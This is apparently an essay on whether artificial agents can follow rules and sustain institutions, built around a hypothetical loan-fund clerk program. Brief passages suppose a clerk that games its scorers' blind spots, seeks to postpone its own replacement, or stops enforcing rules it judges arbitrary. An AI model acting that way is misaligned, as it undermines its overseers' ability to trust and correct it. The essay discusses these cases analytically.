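# Whether artificial agents can follow rules and sustain institutions without motives of their own

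## The question and the concepts it depends on

Money, property, courts and contracts exist because people follow certain rules and give certain things a status, treating a printed slip as a banknote or a woman in a robe as a judge. Whether artificial agents could do the same is a question for philosophy, legal theory and computer science. Software can carry out many of the steps, but it may have no reason of its own to care whether the rules are followed. Theorists disagree about whether an institution needs agents with such reasons or only agents that behave as though they had them.

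To make the disagreement concrete, suppose the members of a small loan fund have a program, the clerk, handle its loans and repayments. The clerk checks each loan application against the fund's rules: only members may borrow, and nobody may take a second loan before repaying the first. It records the loans that pass and refuses the others. When a repayment is late, it adds a fine to the borrower's account. For this example, the clerk could be a few dozen lines of code, a system that learned the job by trial and error, or a language model that is given the rulebook anew each morning.

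### Four questions about the clerk

Something conforms to a rule if it behaves as the rule prescribes, whatever causes the behavior. An auditor could therefore check whether the clerk conforms by comparing the ledger with the rulebook. A vending machine also conforms to the rule that nobody gets a drink without paying.

To follow a rule is to do what it prescribes because it prescribes it, so the ledger is much less help in deciding whether the clerk follows the rules. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026) starts with drivers who slow down before a speed camera and speed up after it. Such drivers treat the fine as a price, which someone in enough of a hurry may choose to pay. A norm, on the paper's account, stops certain gains from counting as reasons at all. In one example, a program negotiates a deal by email and must keep its client's messages confidential.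 If confidentiality works as a norm, the chance to close a stalled deal is no reason to disclose anything, although a threat to somebody's safety might be. By the same standard, a clerk that refuses second loans only because refusing earns it a better score is treating the score as those drivers treat the fine. Giving a language-model clerk the rulebook does not settle the matter, because, as Baum and colleagues point out, a system can have a rule in view without the rule governing what it does. Philosophers disagree sharply about how much the word "because" requires in the definition of rule-following.

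Can clerks like this one sustain the institution? They would have to do more than follow the rules themselves. According to *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026), a society of AI agents requires a shared structure that fixes which acts are allowed, what information is visible, how to adjudicate conflicts and what follows from a violation. Programs that trade and exchange messages across the open internet without a common way of resolving disputes do not qualify. The clerk already provides part of this structure. It makes second loans impossible, which computer scientists call regimentation, and it fines late repayment, which they call enforcement.

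How well a fine works, though, depends on who has to pay it. Ghoroghi (2026) writes in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* that sanctions in an electronic institution "bite only insofar as agents value what the institution controls". Theorists also disagree about whether every institution needs formal punishments. The social scientist Jon Elster holds that every institution does, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* gives the counterexample of a long-standing system of informal exchange between societies that share no laws.

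The artificial clerk can also face cases that the rulebook does not provide for. Suppose the payment network fails on the day repayments are due, and forty of them arrive a day late. The rule prescribes forty fines. A human clerk would probably hesitate, and might call someone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, institutions do well to leave officeholders some discretion because no set of rules covers every contingency and rules need interpreting. Sustaining the fund therefore includes knowing what to do about the late repayments, which the artificial clerk's three routines of recording, refusing and fining do not obviously cover.

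Suppose that only programs, and no people, use the fund, borrowing processing time from one another through the clerk. The remaining question is whether they could create loans among themselves or whether there would only be entries in a ledger. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) includes a similar exercise for AI systems. One prompt describes a virtual world that humans cannot enter and asks for a constitution for the AI nation inside it, with rights, obligations and red lines. A companion prompt is nearly identical, except that humans can enter. An AI system can produce such a text, but people set the exercise, and a list of rights becomes a constitution only if something gives it force among the agents it describes. Some terms are needed to explain what that might be.

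### Rules that create what they describe

Many rules govern activities that people could do without them, as table manners govern eating. Philosophers call these regulative rules. A requirement that the fund's clerk answer every letter within two days would be one. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, the American philosopher John Searle distinguishes them from constitutive rules, which create the activity they govern. Without the rules of chess, people could move the pieces around, but there would be no checkmate. Constitutive rules have the general form "X counts as Y in context C". In the fund, an approved entry in the ledger (X) counts as a loan (Y) among the members (C). Without that rule, people could still hand coins to one another, but doing so would not make a loan.

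The formula is powerful because it can be applied to its own results, though Searle admits that it looks weak. Certain noises count as an English sentence, uttering the sentence counts as making a promise, the promise counts as a contract, and a contract of the right sort counts as getting married. In the fund, similarly, a loan unpaid after thirty days could count as a default, and a default could count as grounds for expulsion.

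Each round assigns a status, and with it a function that the thing could not perform by its physical make-up alone. Searle calls this a status function. A knife, by contrast, cuts because of its blade. Smith and Searle (2003), in *The Construction of Social Reality*, illustrate status functions with a tribe that builds a wall around its territory. Over the years the wall crumbles until only a line of stones remains. The stones could not keep anybody out, yet the neighbours still treat the line as a boundary. A banknote works in the same way. The fact that it is money is an institutional fact, which is a fact that holds only because people or agents treat something as having a status. Searle (2007), in *What Is an Institution?*, defines an institution as any collectively accepted system of rules, procedures or practices that enables people to create institutional facts.

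People create statuses for the rights and duties that come with them. Once the entry counts as a loan, the borrower has a duty to repay and the fund has a right to the money. Searle calls rights, duties, permissions and authority deontic powers. He argues that recognising such a power means recognising a desire-independent reason, which is a reason to act that holds whatever the agent wants. If he has promised to give a lecture, he has a reason to give it even if he wakes up wanting to stay in bed. He may well come to want to give it, but then the obligation has produced the desire, whereas ordinarily the desire comes first and supplies the reason. Searle finds nothing like this among other animals and believes that only humans can create a reality by declaring that it exists. He has a separate argument, based on free will, against extending this capacity to machines.

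Statuses also depend on continued recognition. In his reply to Barry Smith, Searle says that institutional facts last "as long as they are recognized", and this recognition can be tacit. Introducing a guest to Congress as the president, for example, reinforces the presidency. The Russian revolutionaries wanted everybody to say "comrade" because the old forms of address helped maintain the old statuses. Similarly, a twenty-euro note pays for lunch only because people continue to accept it as money.

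Most money is not paper. Searle described a bank as keeping a record of a customer's money in magnetic traces on a disk, with payments consisting of changes to that record. If those traces are money, a machine such as the clerk might look after money by looking after the traces. Smith objected that the traces only represent money, much as an IOU records a debt without being the debt, and that destroying every record of a debt would not destroy the debt itself. Searle conceded that he had been wrong to call computer traces and credit cards forms of money. So if the clerk's ledger burned, the members would still owe what they owed before, provided they went on recognising the debts. If the ledger kept updating itself long after the last member had forgotten the fund, the loans it recorded would, on Searle's account, no longer exist.

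Recognition cannot simply be whatever most people believe at the moment. Smith imagines that he has murdered a homeowner, buried her under concrete in the cellar and altered the land register. Everybody now counts him as the owner, but he is not. Searle's general answer to such cases is that we can say this only by appealing to criteria for ownership that people also recognise, and that ought to prevail over their mistaken belief in the particular case. That seems right as far as it goes. It also implies, though neither philosopher says so, that a machine clerk could apply the criteria correctly even when every member of the community had the facts wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a harder case from the economic philosopher Francesco Guala, in which everyone believes that their currency is money when in fact it has become worthless.

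It is also unclear what makes recognition "collective". According to Smit and Buekens (2023), Searle holds that the recognition that makes an institutional fact is essentially collective and cannot be reduced to the separate recognition of individuals. On that view, a thousand programs each disposed to honour the clerk's entries would not be enough. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig requires less. He analyses collective acceptance as the interlocking intentions of individuals to bring something about by a shared plan, and it is at least easier to say what a program would need to meet that condition.

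Guala, following Frank Hindriks, doubts that constitutive rules add anything to regulative ones. On this view, "a note from the central bank counts as money" merely names a pattern of behaviour, which is governed by an ordinary regulative rule, "use the note as a medium of exchange". Squirrel pelts become money when people trade with them, without any prior declaration. Someone on Searle's side can reply that no set of instructions about who is to use what mentions rights, which are what needed explaining. The dispute matters for the fund without people because, if use is enough, programs that accept one another's tokens already have money.

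The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used "the internal point of view" to mean the attitude of someone who accepts a rule as a standard for their own conduct and for criticising the conduct of others. Shapiro explains in *What Is the Internal Point of View?* that people may hold this attitude for any motive, so a judge who applies the law only to collect a salary can still hold it.

### Three senses of "motivation"

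Saying that the clerk has no motives of its own could mean three things. It could mean that the clerk has no goals at all, and its code merely turns applications into entries and refusals. It could also mean that the clerk has only the goals set by the rule or the designer's instruction, as it would if its designer had trained it to keep arrears low. Such a clerk would have independent motivation if it also came to try to grow the fund or postpone its own replacement, though nobody had asked for either. Finally, it could mean that the clerk never takes the rule itself as a reason to act, in the way that Searle takes his promise as a reason to get out of bed. Taking a rule as a reason is distinct from having independent motivation, because an agent with many goals of its own may see every rule as an obstacle, while an agent with none might conceivably still act on a rule because it is the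 rule.

Designers of agent institutions have begun to take positions on this, usually without separating the senses. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) adapts the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who thought that social order depends on people absorbing norms as values and feeling committed to their roles. According to the paper, those assumptions do not transfer directly to AI agents, and mechanism design has to take their place. *Institutional AI* (2026) treats institutional rules as external constraints on behaviour and does not describe the agent's internal processes. It adds a formal sanction for breaking a rule, which an instruction in a prompt lacks. Neither proposal relies on agents taking rules as reasons, but both still rely on agents having goals. Mechanism design, in Ghoroghi's summary, fixes a desired outcome and looks for a game in which self-interested players will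 produce it, so it cannot work with players that want nothing.

So a claim that machines can or cannot run institutions "without motivation" means little until one specifies the question and the sense of "motivation". Conformity by definition requires no motivation in any sense, but motivation can affect whether a given clerk conforms. A clerk without goals conforms as long as its code is correct. One trained to keep arrears low may start turning away members who are entitled to a loan but look risky, and one with independent motivation may do so for purposes that nobody anticipated. A clerk that treated the rules as reasons for acting would follow them even when they conflicted with its other goals, unless it misread them.

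Which agents can follow rules depends on which sense of "motive" following requires. If any goal is enough, including the goal of matching the rulebook, the language-model clerk may already qualify. If a rule can guide only an agent with purposes that the rule might frustrate, following requires independent motivation, which excludes every clerk that merely carries out its design, however faultlessly. If following requires taking the rule as a reason, private purposes are irrelevant, and the question is what happens between the rule and the output.

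Fines can sustain the fund only if the borrowers have goals, but the clerk that imposes the fines needs none. If the borrowers are programs, goals from a designer would serve as well as independent ones, provided the fine deprives them of something they pursue. It is less clear what an agent needs to treat the forty late payers sensibly. It might need some concern of its own for the fund, or to take the fund's rules as reasons, or it might need only a good prediction of what the founders would have wanted. Hart's salaried judge fits neither view neatly, since he accepts the law as a standard and does so for the money. It is also hard to say whether a machine could share his attitude. Hart's theory makes the existence of legal systems depend on officials having this attitude, but Kaplan (2023) argues in *The Internal Point of View* that philosophers have lacked an adequate account of what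 it is.

For programs on their own, the answer depends on what recognition involves. If using tokens in exchange is enough to make them money, agents with any goals that trade can serve could create money. If recognition means acknowledging reasons that hold whatever one wants, agents that never take a rule as a reason create no debts or property, and giving them more goals will not help. The role of independent motivation is harder to assess. Searle describes an obligation as something that overrides inclination. An agent with no inclinations apart from the rule would have nothing for the obligation to override, and it is unclear whether that would make the obligation empty or just very easy to keep.

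## Philosophical accounts of what following a rule requires

An artificial clerk that never breaks a fund's rules conforms to them, but philosophers disagree about what else following them requires. Some think the agent must have an idea of the rule, others that it must have a history of selection or belong to a community that corrects mistakes. A few think the agent has to care. Most were writing about people or animals, so one has to infer what they would say about the clerk.

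### Acting on the idea of a rule

In *On Moral Principles*, an extract from his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant writes that everything in nature works according to laws, but that only rational beings can act "according to the conception of laws", a capacity he calls a will. A falling stone conforms to the law of gravity without any idea of it, whereas a borrower can repay on the first of the month because she knows the rule requires it.

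In the preface to the same book (*Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* in an older translation), Kant says that a morally good act must be done for the sake of the law, which takes more than having the idea of it. Otherwise the act's conformity to the law is "very contingent and uncertain", because a different principle will sometimes produce the right act and often the wrong one. His best-known example is a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price because honesty is good for business. If honesty stopped being profitable, he would presumably change his prices.

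The clerk made of a few dozen lines of code is closer to the stone than to the borrower, because its code produces refusals without any conception of the rule. The same is true of the trained clerk, unless its training happened to produce a representation of the rule. The language-model clerk is the best candidate of the three for following a rule, since it receives the rulebook as input every morning and changing a sentence in the rulebook can change what it does.

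Kant's point about reliability does not count against the coded clerk, however. The shopkeeper's honesty is uncertain because he has another aim, whereas the coded clerk has no aims. Kant says that if nature's only purpose were human happiness, instinct would have achieved it more reliably than reason. By the same logic, a hard-coded refusal may protect the fund better than a conscientious official. A Kantian could reply that someone had to understand the rule to write the code, and that the clerk goes wrong wherever the code differs from the rule, as it might for the forty payments that a network failure delayed. Both points are true, but a Kantian who makes them concedes that the understanding can be the programmer's.

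Kant also bears on whether an obligation would be empty for an agent with no inclinations apart from the rule. He writes that if reason infallibly determines a being's will, the being does whatever it recognises as objectively necessary. Such a being still acts on the law, but Kant thinks the word "ought" does not apply to it, because nothing in it inclines it to do otherwise. So for Kant, following a rule requires reason but not independent motivation. In morality, he also held that a rational will must be the author of the law that binds it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*. It is hard to see how a clerk that merely receives its rulebook each morning could meet that condition.

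### Plus, quus and the regress

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a deeper problem with the idea of a rule in his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A pupil learns to continue a series by adding 2 and does so correctly up to 1000, but then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil says that he was going on in the same way. The teacher can offer another rule for applying the first, but the pupil can misunderstand that one too. If applying a rule always took an interpretation, each interpretation would need another, and nobody could ever apply a rule. Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation and that shows in what people do.

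The American philosopher Saul Kripke turned these remarks into a sceptical argument in 1982, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out the steps. The clerk can stand in for Kripke's human calculator. Suppose it has only ever added repayments smaller than 57 euros. Now define an operation called quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
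x quus y = 5, otherwise

Last week the clerk received 56 and 56 and recorded 112. Yesterday it received 20 and 30 and recorded 50. These entries, like all the others in the ledger, are correct for both plus and quus. Today two members repay 68 and 57. The clerk should record 125 if it has been adding all along and 5 if it has been "quadding". What makes it true that the rule was plus?

Kripke agrees that the quus hypothesis is wild, but if it is false, some fact must make it false. His sceptic allows perfect memory and complete access to everything in the mind and past behaviour of the person doing the sum, and still denies that any such fact exists. The person will naturally say that she had the instruction "add" in mind, but the sceptic can reinterpret "add" in the same way as the plus sign.

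Kripke also considered whether inspecting a machine could show which rule it follows. Suppose the clerk keeps its daily total in a counter that holds only the numbers from 0 to 255 and restarts from 0 when it overflows. It receives 200 and 100 and records 44, which is 300 minus 256. It may have added wrongly, or it may have correctly performed addition modulo 256, which programmers sometimes want. The circuits would be the same in both cases, so inspecting them would not settle the question. Kripke's answer is that a physical machine malfunctions only relative to what its designer meant it to do. This does not explain what the designer meant, but it gives a reasonable result for the clerk. There is a right total for the day, and it depends on what the clerk's builders meant it to do.

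Another suggestion is that an agent's rule is the one it is disposed to conform to, including in cases that have not come up. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, any candidate for the missing fact has to sort all possible answers into correct and incorrect ones. Dispositions do not cover every case, because some numbers are too large for any person or machine to handle, and the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers. Many philosophers add that the fact must bear on what the agent ought to do, though others deny that meaning has this normative side. This requirement is also a problem for the dispositional account, because people are disposed to make mistakes, and an agent whose rule was whatever it was disposed to do could never break it. If a bug made the clerk skip every fine that falls due on 29 February, for example, skipping those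 fines would be part of its rule.

Kripke proposes a solution that he attributes to Wittgenstein. He stops looking for a fact that makes it true that somebody means addition by "plus", and asks instead when a community is entitled to say that they do. Roughly, the community is entitled to say so when the person's answers agree with everyone else's often enough. The clerk meets this standard more easily than most of the fund's members.

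The sceptical arguments about rule-following, if they succeed, count against people as much as machines. The philosopher Paul Boghossian, whom the Encyclopedia quotes, observes that they work against anything supposed to have content, whether or not it is a mind.

### Patterns that exist because of selection

Wilfrid Sellars described a similar regress in *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954). If learning a language meant learning to obey its rules, the learner would need another language in which to understand those rules, and so on. Sellars avoided the regress by describing a kind of behaviour between obeying a rule and happening to conform to it. Bees returning to the hive, for example, perform a dance of turns and wiggles. They don't intend the dance, but each wiggle occurs because of the whole pattern, since bees with that pattern survived. Sellars later defined such behaviour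 as showing a pattern because the tendency to produce it "has been selectively reinforced", while tendencies to depart from it died out (quoted in Waggish's *Sellars on Following a Rule*).

This describes the trained clerk almost exactly. It refuses second loans because refusals earned a good score and approvals did not. On Sellars's view, it therefore does more than conform to the rule but does not yet obey it. Sellars later distinguished rules about what someone ought to do from rules about how things ought to be. A clock ought to strike on the quarter-hour, although it cannot obey rules, and its owner, who can, ought to keep it wound. The coded clerk is more like the clock. Children learning to talk also start in the clock's position, with parents who correct them, but they eventually learn to correct themselves and their own children.

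It can be unclear which rule the training reinforced. Suppose that no application in the clerk's training was for more than 5,000 euros. The same scores would then have reinforced both "refuse every second loan" and "refuse every second loan up to 5,000 euros". Sellars can reply that the trainers knew which rule they meant. That works for a clerk with human trainers, but in a fund that only programs use, some program would have to be able to mean one rule rather than the other, as the trainers did.

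In *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, Ruth Millikan (1990) tries to explain rule-following without a trainer. She starts with the male hoverfly, which hovers in one place and darts after passing females, and also after pebbles and distant birds. It turns to intercept its target rather than flying towards it, and the turn depends on where the target's image falls on its retina and how fast the image is moving. The turn should equal the angle of the image from the centre, minus a tenth of the image's angular velocity, plus or minus 180 degrees. If an image is 60 degrees off centre and moves at 100 degrees per second, this gives 60 − 10 − 180 = −130, so the fly should make a turn of 130 degrees.

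The fly almost certainly has no inner statement of this rule. It has a mechanism that it inherited because conforming to the rule brought its ancestors to females. Millikan says that conforming is therefore the mechanism's biological purpose, as pumping blood is the heart's, and she takes it to be the fly's purpose too. A blind hoverfly has no disposition to make the turn, but making it is still the standard for him. If the wind blows a fly round to the correct angle, the fly conforms without showing any competence. Millikan can therefore explain the gap between what the fly does and what it is supposed to do without appealing to desire.

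Millikan then constructs a fly's version of quus. If no ancestor of the fly ever met a female whose image moved clockwise at between 500 and 510 degrees per second, then a "quoverfly" rule, under which the fly does nothing in that range, fits every successful chase in history. But the exception did nothing to bring about those successes, so it is not part of the fly's purpose. Likewise, a red, fur-lined coat keeps its owner warm because it is fur-lined, and its color is irrelevant. Millikan thinks that what people mean by "plus" has the same sort of basis, through very general human mechanisms for forming concepts.

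New purposes can come from learning. A rat that falls ill after eating soap will avoid whatever tastes like soap, and avoiding soap becomes one of its purposes, even if no rat ever had that purpose before. This is true even if the soap was harmless and an infection made the rat ill, so an agent can have a rule that does it no good.

Millikan's purposes are biological, so her account has to be extended somewhat to cover the clerk. Elsewhere she allows artefacts to get their functions from what their makers intended, which would give the coded clerk the purpose of refusing second loans, much as a tin-opener has the purpose of opening tins. The trained clerk's settings survived because of what they did, which is at least close to selection. If it is close enough, the clerk has a purpose that nobody wrote into it. The purpose of the hoverfly's chase is to catch females, because only real catches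 produced descendants. Training, however, kept the clerk's settings because they scored well, so where the scorers consistently overlooked some kind of bad loan, it favoured approving that kind. By Millikan's test, the clerk's purpose may therefore be to satisfy the scorers, which would make it uncomfortably similar to the drivers who treat a speeding fine as a price.

Critics can ask Millikan why the quoverfly rule counts as the more complicated one. She admits that she assumes an objective difference between natural and artificial properties, and says that defending common-sense ontology is not her project. That is fair, but her solution is only as good as the assumption. Donald Davidson's Swampman example, in which lightning accidentally creates a perfect duplicate of a person, raises a different worry. Millikan's view commits her to accepting that an accidental duplicate of the clerk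 would have no history and so no purposes, yet would run the fund exactly as well. She can reply that without a history, nothing would make any of the duplicate's outputs a mistake. But the members would probably soon call some of them mistakes, which suggests that members, as well as a history, can supply a standard.

### Being held to a rule

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Robert Brandom accepts that stated rules lead to a regress and that bare regularities fit too many rules. He argues that norms exist where the participants in a practice treat what others do as correct or incorrect. He imagines a community in which people may enter a certain hut only if they display a leaf from a certain tree. The others might beat anyone who enters without one, or they might treat the offender as no longer entitled to attend a festival. Theவுsecond penalty need not cause pain, because it works by changing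 what people count as permitted.

For Brandom, following a rule takes more than responding reliably. A parrot can learn to say "red" when it sees something red, but it doesn't know what follows from something being red or what that rules out. A speaker who calls something red takes on commitments, and others keep track of those commitments and ask for reasons.

The coded clerk is like the parrot in this respect, but the language-model clerk may not be. Suppose a member complains that she has already repaid her first loan, and the clerk asks for the receipt, checks it, withdraws its refusal and tells the treasurer that the earlier entry was wrong. If it does this kind of thing consistently, and the members hold it to what it says, it is doing much of what Brandom requires of someone who follows norms. Fines work only on agents that want to keep their money, but taking away the clerk's authority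 to approve loans changes its standing whatever it wants.

Millikan denies that agreement with a community could provide the standard, at least for truth. Someone who plays chess by different rules from everyone else is either mistaken about the game or playing another one. Someone who says something false fails differently, like a player of jackstraws who moves other straws while picking one up. The community's opinion doesn't affect whether the straws moved. If all the members and the clerk agreed that 68 and 57 made 5, the total would still be 120 euros short.

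Brandom replies that each participant distinguishes what is right from what others take to be right, and can accuse everyone else of error, so the correct answer need not be the one the community accepts. But these accusations must themselves be correct or incorrect, and Brandom accepts that his explanation never reaches a level without norms. This will disappoint anyone who hoped to explain norms in terms of something simpler, but it supports the possibility of a fund without people, since programs that really kept track of one another's commitments would not need a human being to get them started. The same problem remains of whether the programs would be doing that or only exchanging messages that people would interpret that way.

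### Caring and endorsing

The philosopher John Haugeland thought that the main thing rule-following requires is caring about something. In *Understanding Natural Language* (1979), he wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He was discussing why machines failed to understand ordinary stories, which depend on things like shame and pride that matter to someone with a life to lead. In a later essay, *Truth and Rule-Following*, he applied a related thought to games and science. A chess player has to insist on the rules. If a rook turns up on a square it could not have reached, she stops to find out what happened, and if the pieces will not stay where the rules allow, she gives up the game.

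*Rule-governed Practices in the Natural World* draws on Sellars and Haugeland to stress the social side of rules and argue that genuine rule-following requires resilience. This is a demanding standard for the clerk. Suppose that after the network failure the ledger shows a member who has repaid more than she borrowed but is also in arrears. The coded clerk adds the fine. The language-model clerk might notice and even report that something is wrong, but Haugeland's test would be whether it kept working on the problem if the treasurer told it to carry on as normal.

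An engineer can object that insistence is only more behaviour. A routine could stop all lending whenever two balances conflict, and another could refuse to restart until someone had found the cause. If giving a damn amounts to this, she can build it, and if it involves something more, Haugeland needs to explain what difference that makes to the fund. His best answer is probably that routines catch the failures somebody foresaw, while a committed player treats any breakdown as her problem, including ones nobody has imagined. That difference is real, but it is one of degree. It does not rule out an artificial agent that treats breakdowns this way, and not every human clerk seems to do so.

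Frodo Podschwadek (2017) asks for endorsement rather than the commitment Haugeland asks for. *Do androids dream of normative endorsement?* describes MU14, a maintenance robot in a military facility. Frank, a slightly drunk co-worker, is blocking a doorway the robot needs to use. MU14 believes that tasering Frank would clear the doorway, but also that it would be wrong. The robot's restraint is its own because it further believes that it is good to accept this moral belief as a valid verdict on the plan. Had MU14 left Frank alone for fear of being dismantled, it would have behaved correctly without deserving praise.

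Podschwadek does not require consciousness, because he defines beliefs by their function in the system. But a robot that can reflect on a moral rule and accept it can also reject it. He thinks this is a realistic possibility, because moral rules are incomplete and sometimes inconsistent, and a clever machine might notice that fairly soon. Designers could prevent it by making the rules immune to reflection, if that is technically feasible, but the robot would then be a good moral agent only in the sense that a tool is good when it does its job well.

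The fund could presumably have a clerk that is only a reliable tool, and most lenders would be content with that. If the members want a clerk that deserves credit for its honesty, they must accept one that could conclude that the ban on second loans is arbitrary and stop enforcing it. The language-model clerk can already produce a sentence endorsing the ban, but that does not show that the endorsement is connected to its refusing second loans.

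Podschwadek considers the objection that people rarely reason in three layers and mostly act from habit. He replies that they could question their habits, and that this capacity is what matters. He also considers the objection that a determined machine could not really choose, and answers that praising and blaming do not depend on settling determinism. Kant's being whose reason infallibly determines its will is a harder case for him. It acts on the law and cannot reject it, so the power to reject a rule does not seem essential to acting on it. Podschwadek can answer that he was discussing praise, and that people praise someone only if they assume she could have done otherwise. But then his argument does not show what following a rule requires. Hart's salaried judge, who accepts the law as a standard in order to keep his income, follows the law without earning moral credit for it.

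### When a machine has reasons

John Hooker accepts that an agent's goals can be implanted. In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018), he defines an action as behaviour that can be explained both by causes, such as biology or circuits, and by reasons that the agent could give. A mosquito's bite and a hiccup have only the causal explanation, while holding one's breath to stop the hiccups has both.

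Hooker imagines a household robot that, when its owner asks why it has not done the dishes, explains that its joints are beginning to rust and its mechanic has told it to stay away from water. If the owner can routinely talk to it like this, Hooker says, she can rationally regard it as an agent, even if she knows its program well enough to predict everything it does. He disagrees with Daniel Dennett, who on Hooker's reading attributes free choice only where behaviour is too complex to explain mechanically. Nor does Hooker think it matters that somebody else chose the robot's goals, since many of ours come from nature and society.

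By this standard, the coded clerk is in the same position as the mosquito. An observer can say that it refused the loan because the member already had one, but the clerk cannot offer that as its reason or connect it with anything else. The language-model clerk can do both, but Hooker would need to hear more of the conversation to judge whether it meets the standard.

One worry is that the clerk is making up its reasons. Hooker considers a similar case, in which the owner plays along with the robot while telling herself that it is only a machine. He replies that if she chooses to deal with it as an agent, and it is rational for her to explain its behaviour by its reasons, consistency commits her to treating it as one. This answers an owner who is merely stubborn, but it doesn't help with a clerk that cites the ban on second loans while also turning away first-time borrowers from one street.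 The ban would not explain those refusals, so the clerk would fail Hooker's own condition that it be rational to explain the behaviour by the reasons given. He also says that people must be able to tell whether a machine has reasons and what they are. His account is therefore more demanding than the conversation about rust suggests.

Hooker also argues that a truly autonomous machine would be ethical. Someone who lies because it is convenient relies on others not doing the same, since otherwise nobody would believe the lie. He says such reasoning is incoherent and therefore cannot explain behaviour, so unethical behaviour is not really action. This is hard to accept, because most people would say that a swindler acts, and for reasons that are easy to understand. It also conflicts with Podschwadek's account, in which a robot becomes dangerous by reasoning too well about inconsistent rules.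 Even if Hooker is right about ethics, the fund's rules are not ethical principles, so his clerk would enforce them only as long as it found them ethical, and could properly ignore an instruction to cheat a member.

### How far argument can go

Neither a perfect ledger nor a rulebook in its input proves that the clerk follows the rules. Anyone who says that the clerk cannot follow rules because it wants nothing must explain what is wrong with Millikan's example of the hoverfly, which can fall short of a standard without wanting to meet it.

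Training may have left a particular clerk with something that represents the ban on second loans, or only with a sensitivity to what its scorers noticed. Philosophical argument can't establish which, but a researcher could start to find out by changing one sentence of the rulebook overnight, or by sending in applications of a kind that the scorers always overlooked. Choosing among the accounts would still partly be a decision about what the word "following" is for, since an auditor who wants to predict next year's ledger and a member who wants to know whom to blame use it for different purposes.

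Whether an institution needs anyone who follows rules in the more demanding senses is a separate question. Even if Haugeland is right that the clerk does not give a damn, the loans might still go out and come back for fifty years, as long as someone handled whatever the rulebook did not cover.

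## Thought experiments about whole societies: machines, devils and angels

One way to test whether an institution needs something from its members is to imagine a society whose members lack it. Kant imagined a nation of devils, who care only about themselves. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz imagined angels, who are never tempted to do wrong, and H. L. A. Hart described a population that obeys the law like sheep. Searle treated constructing a society as an engineering problem and concluded that programs would not be enough.

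### Searle's engineering problem

Searle makes the argument in *Making the Social World* (2010), and Tsohatzidis notes in his review that much of the book updates Searle's earlier account of institutional facts. According to Giovagnoli's *Computational Ontology and Deontology* (2013), Searle concludes that deontology, the field of rights and duties, counts against a "computational" or "algorithmic" view of consciousness. On that view, a mind is conscious because it runs the right program, so an engineer could in principle build citizens from programs, but Searle thinks the engineer would fail to give them duties.

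His reason involves what he calls the gap, the experience that one's reasons do not fix one's decision. In his Palermo lecture *Consciousness and The Problem of Free Will*, Searle (2010) gives the example of choosing a presidential candidate. He had considerations for and against, but he did not feel them forcing his choice. After deciding, a person still has to act, and learning French or swimming the English Channel then takes continued effort. Searle treats deciding, starting to act and continuing as three parts of one continuous gap. Digestion has no such gap, and neither does perception, since someone who looks at an object in broad daylight cannot choose what to see.

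Searle also argues that people cannot act without presupposing that they are free. A diner who has to choose between pork and veal cannot tell the waiter that he is a determinist and will wait to see what happens. Even if he refuses to choose, he has to regard the refusal as a free act.

The lecture is not about institutions, but together with what Searle writes about them elsewhere it yields an argument for the conclusion that Giovagnoli reports:

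1. Institutions consist of statuses that carry rights and duties.
2. A duty works by giving those who recognise it a reason to act that does not depend on what they want.
3. Such a reason has work to do only for an agent that could act on it or fail to, and so only for an agent in the gap.
4. Only a conscious agent can be in the gap.
5. A program has no gap, because its current state and its input fix what it does next.
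6. So duties would have no work to do among agents that were merely running programs. They do have work to do among people, so human consciousness is not merely the running of a program.

The first two steps restate Searle's theory of institutions. The link between reasons and the gap comes from his view that rational action presupposes freedom. The claim about programs is the least explicit in his lecture, but the conclusion doesn't follow without something like it.

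The argument has some intuitive force. Suppose the treasurer of the loan fund wants to give her brother a second loan. Her duty to refuse matters because she might not refuse. Telling the coded clerk that it has the same duty would achieve nothing, because its code determines whether it approves the loan. Searle's *Mind*, reviewed in *Free Will and the Analytical Mind* (Blunden, 2006), treats drug addicts and people acting on a hypnotist's suggestion as exceptions to the usual experience of freedom. An addict may take the drug even though he knows he promised to stop. On this argument, a program would always be in the addict's position.

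### Does an obligation need the gap?

It is unclear whether institutions need a real gap or only the experience of one. Searle says in the lecture that determinism seems overwhelmingly likely to be true on present knowledge, although he stresses how little anyone knows about the brain. If it is true, money and courts still exist, and people keep promises and repay loans even though earlier causes settled that they would. Institutions then need, at most, agents who take their choices to be open, and a program is not disqualified from taking part in them just because its state and input fix its next step.

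Searle could reply that a program does not experience its choices as open, because it experiences nothing. But this reply assumes that running a program is not enough for consciousness, which is what the argument was meant to prove.

John McCarthy (2000), one of the founders of artificial intelligence, writes that useful robots will need a kind of free will similar to ours and that people will have to design it into them. He does not try to reassure people who are troubled by determinism. He distinguishes having choices from being conscious of having them, which takes more structure in the agent, and he thinks that robots need both. An artificial clerk that considers approving a loan application, refusing it or referring it to the treasurer has choices in a modest sense. If it can also represent that it could have approved the loan, and use this when deciding what to do next, it has at least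 some of the further structure. It can do all this even if its decisions are caused.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same application and rulebook can lead to different answers, but Searle would not count this as a gap. As Alfred Mele explains in his review of *Freedom and Neurobiology*, Searle thinks the prior causes of a free decision are not sufficient to produce it, yet the agent's reasons still explain what she does. Searle suggests that consciousness inherits the indeterminacy of quantum physics without its randomness.

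Kaufmann (2005), in *Self-in-a-Vat*, finds this inheritance suspiciously selective. She points out that billiard balls also consist of particles that quantum mechanics describes, yet their paths are perfectly predictable. She adds that even if a person's mental states did not determine her action, a habit or something in her surroundings could do so just as well as a free self could. Her objection seems right, and it also bears on the treasurer, who refuses her brother because she understands the rule and gives it weight. It is hard to see what an absence of sufficient causes would add to that explanation.

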